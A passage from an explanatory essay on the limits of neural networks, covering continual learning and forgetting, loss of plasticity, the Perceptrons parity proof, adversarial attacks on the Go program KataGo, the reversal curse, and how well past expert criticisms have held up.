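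Astra's records of play give some idea of how it learned. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" describes two changes to moving parts. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra wrote programs for individual games. For the maze, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. *Schema* (2026) describes agents built around this approach of inferring a program for an unknown environment. Unlike the ideal agent, which considers every such program at once, Astra had to think of each candidate.

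According to ARC Prize, the test is limited because its games are small, always respond to an action in the same way, and have a fixed goal. The median human attempt also lasted only 7.4 minutes, so the test measures quick learning within one session and provides little evidence about learning that has to last.

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a simulated robot test in which the company Artificial Analysis gave nine language models five practice runs at each of ten tasks. The models could save instructions for themselves before facing rooms with new layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71.0 points out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Every model learned to walk around packages without moving them, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

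Grasping may be hard to teach through written instructions, but the problem may also lie outside the models. In an experiment with real robot arms, also reported by Laurente-Ticong, better control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five of ten attempts to all ten. The model was unchanged, so the improvement was another harness effect.

### Children and language models

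The games test what a model can learn after training, but the training itself uses far more language than a child does. Children learn to speak from fewer than 100 million words, while Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion text fragments. At roughly three quarters of a word per fragment, that is 27 trillion words, at least 270,000 times as many as a child learns from.

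The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition begun in 2023, tests how much of this gap better methods can close. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category, and the organisers evaluate them on grammar and other language skills. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues reported that the winning models of 2023 outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Most attempts to imitate childhood by presenting easy text first helped little.

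The winning models were trained on the same text many times, which no child does, and the organisers later limited entrants to ten passes. After the 2024 round, they found a strong relationship between the amount of training computation and the final score. So computation can make up for some of the missing data, and the size of today's training sets, which partly reflects how much text developers have, doesn't show how much a network needs to learn a language.

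The comparison is disputed for other reasons too. A model trained on trillions of words also learns law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, which no child picks up from 100 million words. Children also get a great deal of information that isn't language, as LeCun's estimate of what a four-year-old has seen suggests, and they can ask questions and test their guesses. But vision can't be the whole explanation, because children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently.

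Evolution may also have given children a head start. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it can hold no more than about 6 billion bits. This is far less than the text a large model is trained on, but it could easily encode a good prior or an efficient method of learning. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find that method, whereas a network with random weights starts with little more than its design. On this view, pretraining corresponds partly to evolution and partly to childhood, and it is fairer to compare a trained model with an adult on tasks that are new to both. ARC-AGI makes this comparison, and the best models now do well on it.

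### Learning that lasts

A month in a new job permanently changes an adult. A language model with fixed weights can carry experience between sessions only as text, such as a summary or saved notes. It has to find, read and interpret that text again each time it needs it.

The main obstacle to simply training a model further on each day's experience is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages older skills. This can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and both weights start at 0.

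1. Task A is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Gradient descent raises the two weights together until each is 1.
2. Task B is to output 0 when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. Only $w_1$ affects this answer, so training lowers $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ at 1.
3. On task A, the model now outputs 1 where it used to output 2.

The weights 0 and 2 would solve both tasks, so the model had enough capacity. It forgot task A because the gradient for task B contains no information about task A. The ideal agent can't forget this way, because the weight it gives each hypothesis reflects everything it has seen.

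Mixing old examples with the new ones, a method called replay, solves the problem here, because training on both tasks together leads to the weights 0 and 2. Developers can do much the same when they retrain a large model, but it takes a lot of computation and they have to keep suitable old data.

Another remedy changes fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a language model a large bank of memory slots, of which it uses only a few for any piece of text. When the model learned new facts, they updated only the slots it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. After they trained all the weights on the new facts, the model's score on questions it had handled before fell by 89%. The score fell by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and by only 11% when they updated the selected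 slots, which taught the model the new facts equally well.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor*, also from 2025, that reinforcement learning damages old skills less than training on solutions from other sources, even when both methods teach the new task equally well. The more training changed the model's behaviour on the new task, the more the model forgot. Reinforcement learning reinforces answers the model already produces sometimes, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behaviour.

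*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, published in January 2026 by a group that again included Shenfeld and Agrawal, uses a similar idea to turn short-term learning into lasting learning. One copy of the model has a demonstration of the task in its input, and a second copy tries the task without it. Training moves the second copy's predictions towards those of the first. This stores in the weights an ability that the model previously had only when given the demonstration. In the group's experiments, one model learned several skills in succession without losing the earlier ones.

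### Networks that stop learning

Long training can reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, even when it doesn't need to remember earlier tasks. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training a network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs from the ImageNet collection, then moving it on to a new pair, thousands of times. The network reached up to 89% accuracy on early pairs but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. The researchers tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting can't explain the decline.

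This happens partly because some of the network's units stop responding. In the common type of network they used, a unit that outputs 0 for every input receives a gradient of 0, so further training can't revive it. Other units become near-copies of each other, and many weights grow so large that each update makes little difference.

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues proposed, continual backpropagation, works alongside ordinary gradient descent:

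1. It scores each unit by how active it is and how strongly it affects the next layer.
2. At regular intervals it picks a very small number of the lowest-scoring units and gives them new random incoming weights.
3. It sets their outgoing weights to 0, so the change doesn't disturb the network's present answers.
4. It protects the new units from replacement for a while, to give them time to become useful.

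Networks trained this way kept learning new pairs for thousands of tasks. Keeping the weights small also helped, but Adam, the most widely used version of gradient descent, could make the problem worse. These results are strong evidence that standard training cannot continue forever, but weak evidence of a fundamental barrier, because a modest change to the method removed most of the decline.

It is less clear how much this affects language models, which train mainly on one large mixture of text rather than on thousands of tasks in turn. Springer and colleagues found a related effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They compared two versions of a model with a billion weights, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion text fragments and the other on 3 trillion. After the same further training to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse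 on several standard tests. They traced this to weights that had become more sensitive to change, a different explanation from the dead units in the *Nature* experiments.

None of these experiments followed a model through years of varied work like that of a human career. A convincing test would let a model keep learning in one demanding job, regularly compare it with new employees, and occasionally check whether it had lost any of the other abilities it started with.

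## Limits foreseen by theory and weaknesses found late

We know when several shortcomings of neural networks were found and how capable the systems already were. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a limit on machines that could barely tell shapes apart. In 2022, researchers found a serious weakness in Go programs that had for years been far stronger than any human player.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

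Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network for recognising pictures, in the late 1950s. It had a layer of detectors that each checked a fixed condition, such as "pixels 3 and 7 are both on". A single output unit multiplied the detectors' signals by adjustable weights, added them up, and produced a "yes" if the total was above a threshold. Training changed only these weights. Rosenblatt and his colleagues showed that if any suitable weights existed, training would find them in a finite number of steps.

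In their book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert worked out when suitable weights exist. They assumed that each detector looks at only a few pixels, because the attraction of the machine was that it built an overall judgement from simple local observations. One of their tasks was parity, which here means deciding whether an odd number of pixels are on. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose no detector looks at more than $k$ of the $n$ pixels. We can then write each detector's answer as a weighted sum of products, where each product is 1 if a particular set of at most $k$ pixels are all on, and 0 otherwise.
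2. Parity depends only on how many pixels are on. Averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the pixels therefore gives a perceptron that works equally well, and in which all products of $j$ pixels have the same weight $a_j$.
3. When $m$ pixels are on, $\binom{m}{j}$ of the products of $j$ pixels equal 1, so the total is

$$P(m)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}a_j\binom{m}{j}$$

This is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $k$. To recognise odd numbers, it has to be above the threshold when $m$ is odd and below it when $m$ is even, for every $m$ from 0 to $n$. It must therefore cross the threshold $n$ times, but a polynomial of degree $k$ can cross it at most $k$ times. So $k$ has to be at least $n$, and some detector must look at the whole picture. Minsky and Papert similarly proved that, to decide whether a figure is all in one piece, the detectors have to look at more and more pixels as the picture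 grows.

Extra layers remove the limit, even if every unit stays local. The layers can combine neighbouring results in pairs, as a transformer can with the swaps of the cups. A picture of 1,024 pixels needs ten rounds, and no unit needs more than two inputs. Researchers already knew in 1969 that networks with enough layers could compute any such function, and the book mentions this. But they lacked a good way to train the inner layers. In 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues showed that backpropagation could train them by calculating how a change to any weight would affect the final error.

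The theorem was correct, but Minsky and Papert's pessimism about larger networks didn't follow from it. In a 1971 report for their funders, they wrote that almost nothing was known about perceptrons with an extra layer of adjustable units, but that they believed these could do little more than simple perceptrons. In the 1988 edition of the book, they predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up, partly because training would get stuck at poor solutions. Some researchers objected from the start that the book's definition of a perceptron was much narrower than Rosenblatt's. Even so, many people took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and it often gets part of the blame for the decline in research during the 1970s. Minsky and Papert attributed the decline to a lack of better training methods.

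Parity (whether the number of "on" pixels is odd) is still hard to learn by gradient descent when the network is given only final answers, so their doubts about training had some basis. But useful tasks rarely depend on parity, and networks later learned to recognise photographs and translate languages without solving it.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. KataGo, a free program published in 2019, learned by playing against itself and became even stronger. Many professionals use it to analyse their games.

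Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary used KataGo's own network to predict its replies when looking ahead. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained again. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs.

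The adversary wins by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounding the ring. A human player would see the danger and respond. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until the ring is about to be captured, often until one move before. Looking further ahead helps, but KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

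People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, enough for a professional to be almost certain of beating anyone. Other players have used the same idea to beat several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the weakness is not specific to one network's weights.

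As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although players had been studying KataGo's games for years. Strong players had no reason to try a strategy that loses to amateurs, and it never came up when KataGo played itself. If ordinary play led to such a position once in a million games, a test of 10,000 games would have about a 1% chance of including one. Ratings don't help either, because they place all players on a single scale, which can't represent a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo.

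Theory might even have encouraged false confidence. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops far short of that. Wang and colleagues expected some weak spots, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go, but they could not tell from this where the weak spots were.

Testing weaker versions of KataGo might not have revealed this flaw. The adversary that beat the finished program also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an even earlier one. In Marcus's copying network, by contrast, the failure was visible at the smallest scale.

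### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its practice games from positions with dangerous rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against a repaired version of KataGo by using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested more thorough defences. In one, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. KataGo is stronger when it examines more positions per move.

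| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | KataGo gives away two stones and loses a group | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
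| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |

Most of the successful attacks still relied on a ring. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to handle, but each repaired program seems to have learned to recognise the rings it had practised on without learning the general rule. Changing the network's design didn't help either. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole board, so Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program based on a transformer, but ring attacks beat it too. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only faces a copy of itself may never have to correct a mistake that both sides share.

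The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo looked far ahead, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make the program impractical to exploit. So the experiments don't establish a barrier in principle, and the weakness didn't stop KataGo from becoming superhuman. The experiments do show that a program with excellent average results can still make a mistake that a beginner would avoid, and that fixing one example of the mistake may leave many others.

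### Facts that models recall in only one direction

The reversal curse is a much simpler failure. A language model that has learned "A is B" in training often can't answer the question whose answer is A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, demonstrated it with invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They used 30 facts in each order and wrote each one in 30 different ways, then trained existing models a little further on these sentences. The results for the largest GPT-3 model were as follows:

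| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the training sentences put the name first and the question gave the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The result was the same for the smallest model tested, with 350 million weights, and the largest, with 175 billion. Adding other facts to the training data in both orders, to teach the general pattern, made no difference.

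GPT-4, then one of the most capable models available, showed a similar imbalance for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten tries. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This test is less conclusive than the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. But models without such training showed the same pattern.

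The likely explanation lies in what gradient descent rewards. Leaving out the word "is", the loss on the sentence "A is B" is

$$-\log p(A)-\log p(B\mid A)$$

Training therefore makes B more likely after A, but the formula doesn't make A more likely after B. The update, which Berglund and colleagues call "myopic", may store information about B with the model's representation of A, but nothing pushes it to store information about A with the representation of B.

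The ideal would do better, because statements of identity often occur in both orders and a short program can express the rule that each order implies the other. Suppose a million people each have a unique description. Recording which description belongs to whom takes roughly 20 million bits. A learner that stores each direction separately needs twice that, while a learner that uses the rule needs only one record for both. People who learn such a fact in one order can usually answer in the other, though they find it harder to recite memorised lists backwards.

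Changing how models are trained reduces the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a model with a different training objective got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, an ordinary left-to-right model, got 0%. A special form of further training then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly improved results on reversal tasks by training models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the reversed copies. They also explain that more data alone is a poor remedy because many facts appear only rarely even in trillions of words of text, so some never appear in the other order.

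A model can avoid the problem by looking up the fact, because it easily reverses sentences that are in its input. So the weakness has known remedies and matters mainly when a model has to recall an obscure fact from memory. It is more troubling that nobody documented it until models with the weakness were already in wide use. The test needed only a few dozen invented facts and a small model, so researchers could have found it years earlier.

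### What experts expected in 2019

Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts from machine learning, neuroscience, philosophy and other fields in 2019 and early 2020, shortly before GPT-3 appeared. She asked what might prevent deep learning from matching average adults at the mental skills that economic work requires, and collected 40 limitations. She chose the experts to capture a variety of arguments, so the number of limitations is weak evidence of how many experts were pessimistic.

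One of the 40 was that networks couldn't reliably build sentences or take them apart according to the rules of grammar. They clearly can now. Another was adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to make a network fail. These are still a concern, as the attacks on KataGo showed. Conscious perception was also included, but there is no agreed test for whether a machine has it, and it isn't clear that advanced AI would need it.

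Cremer identified five questions behind the disagreements. One was whether training in sufficiently complex environments would produce planning. Today's models complete programming projects that take people hours and plan their way through unfamiliar games, so the strongest doubts about planning were wrong, although they still have trouble with very long projects. Another was whether deep learning could support learning by intervening in the world. It can, at least in software and games, but it is still unclear whether advanced AI requires far more contact with the physical world.

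The other three questions are whether networks form abstractions, whether their ability to generalise should inspire optimism, and whether they can build compact causal explanations. These are harder to score because they don't specify a system, a task or a level of performance. Supporters can cite models that work out the rules of a new game and write them down as a program, while sceptics can cite the network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law, and both findings can be correct.

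Cremer suggested that pessimists should set tasks that would change their minds if a network solved them, and that optimists should try to solve them. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) describes a related method, in which experts identify milestones that would give early warning of major progress and map how they depend on each other. Such a map would make future lists easier to score. But it can include only abilities that someone has thought of, and nobody was likely to propose noticing an endangered ring of Go stones as a milestone for a superhuman program.

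### Marcus's ten points

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten problems with the neural networks of the time. Nearly every heading includes the words "thus far", so the list mainly described existing systems. But he also warned that the field might be approaching a wall. His examples can be used to check roughly how well each point has held up.

| Criticism in 2018 | Example or comparison he gave | Late 2026 |
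|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | A person can use the invented word "schmister" after one definition | Mixed: models can do this within their input, but training takes far more text than a child hears |
| Transfers poorly | A network that played the game Breakout failed when the paddle moved slightly | Mostly fallen: the best models learn unfamiliar games |
| Has no natural way to handle nested structure | Networks failed when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways | Fallen in practice: models write long programs with many nested parts |
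| Struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" mean different things | Mostly fallen |
| Isn't transparent | Nobody could say what most individual weights did | Stands |
| Doesn't use prior knowledge well | No training set would explain how to free a rope from a bicycle's spokes | Mostly fallen: language models bring general knowledge to new questions |
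| Can't inherently tell causes from correlations | Height and vocabulary both increase as children grow | Too vague to settle |
| Assumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Stands in part: search helps, but the weights stay mostly fixed |
| Can't be fully trusted | Slightly altered stop signs looked like speed limit signs to a network | Stands |
| Is hard to engineer with | Aircraft designers can combine parts with known guarantees | Too vague to settle, though comparable guarantees are still missing |

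The criticisms that mostly no longer hold concern transfer, nested structure, inference and prior knowledge. Each came with examples of things networks couldn't do, and larger networks with better training learned to do most of them. Marcus can reply that some of this progress came from letting models run ordinary programs, as he recommended. But language models improved greatly at inference and general knowledge even without such tools, which counts against his view that these problems lay largely outside the scope of deep learning.

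The criticisms that deep learning is opaque and unreliable have lasted longer because they concern what anyone can guarantee about a network. Many successes don't refute the claim that a system sometimes fails badly. Four years before the Go result, Marcus warned that deep learning systems can be good at most of a domain and still be easy to fool, which describes KataGo well. Researchers had known about such failures in image recognition since 2013, so the general kind of weakness was familiar even though KataGo's stayed hidden.

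The word "inherently" makes the claim about causes impossible to score. A model can explain that growing taller doesn't teach a child words, but someone can always answer that it doesn't grasp this inherently. A better test would give a model two variables that rise together, let it change one, and ask it to predict the other.

### When each limit came to light

The clearest early warnings came from proofs about a network's design or training method, and in each case a fairly ordinary change removed the limit. The weaknesses found late came from what the networks happened to learn in training, which is much harder to predict from the design. We can't estimate from these cases how common hidden weaknesses are, because the table doesn't include any that nobody has found yet.

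| Limit | Foreseen by theory? | First proved or measured | What removed it | What systems could already do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, with local detectors and one trained layer | Yes, by proof | 1969 | More trained layers | Recognise simple patterns |
| Copying odd numbers after training on even ones | Yes, from the network's design | 1997 | Using the same weights for every digit | Small laboratory tasks |
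| Large parities, learned from final answers alone | Yes, by proof | By 2017 | Training on intermediate steps | Beat the best people at Go, but handle language poorly |
| Long serial computations with a fixed number of layers | Yes, if a standard conjecture holds | 2022 | Written intermediate steps | Write fluent text, but reason unreliably |
| Ring-shaped groups in Go | Only that some weakness was likely | 2022 | No defence tested by mid-2024 | Play Go far better than any person |
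| Recalling facts in reverse | No | 2023 | Training in both directions, or having the fact in the input | Serve the public as general assistants |
| Learning unfamiliar games efficiently | Expected, but not from a theorem | 2026 | Newer models with fuller records of earlier play | Complete programming tasks that take people hours |
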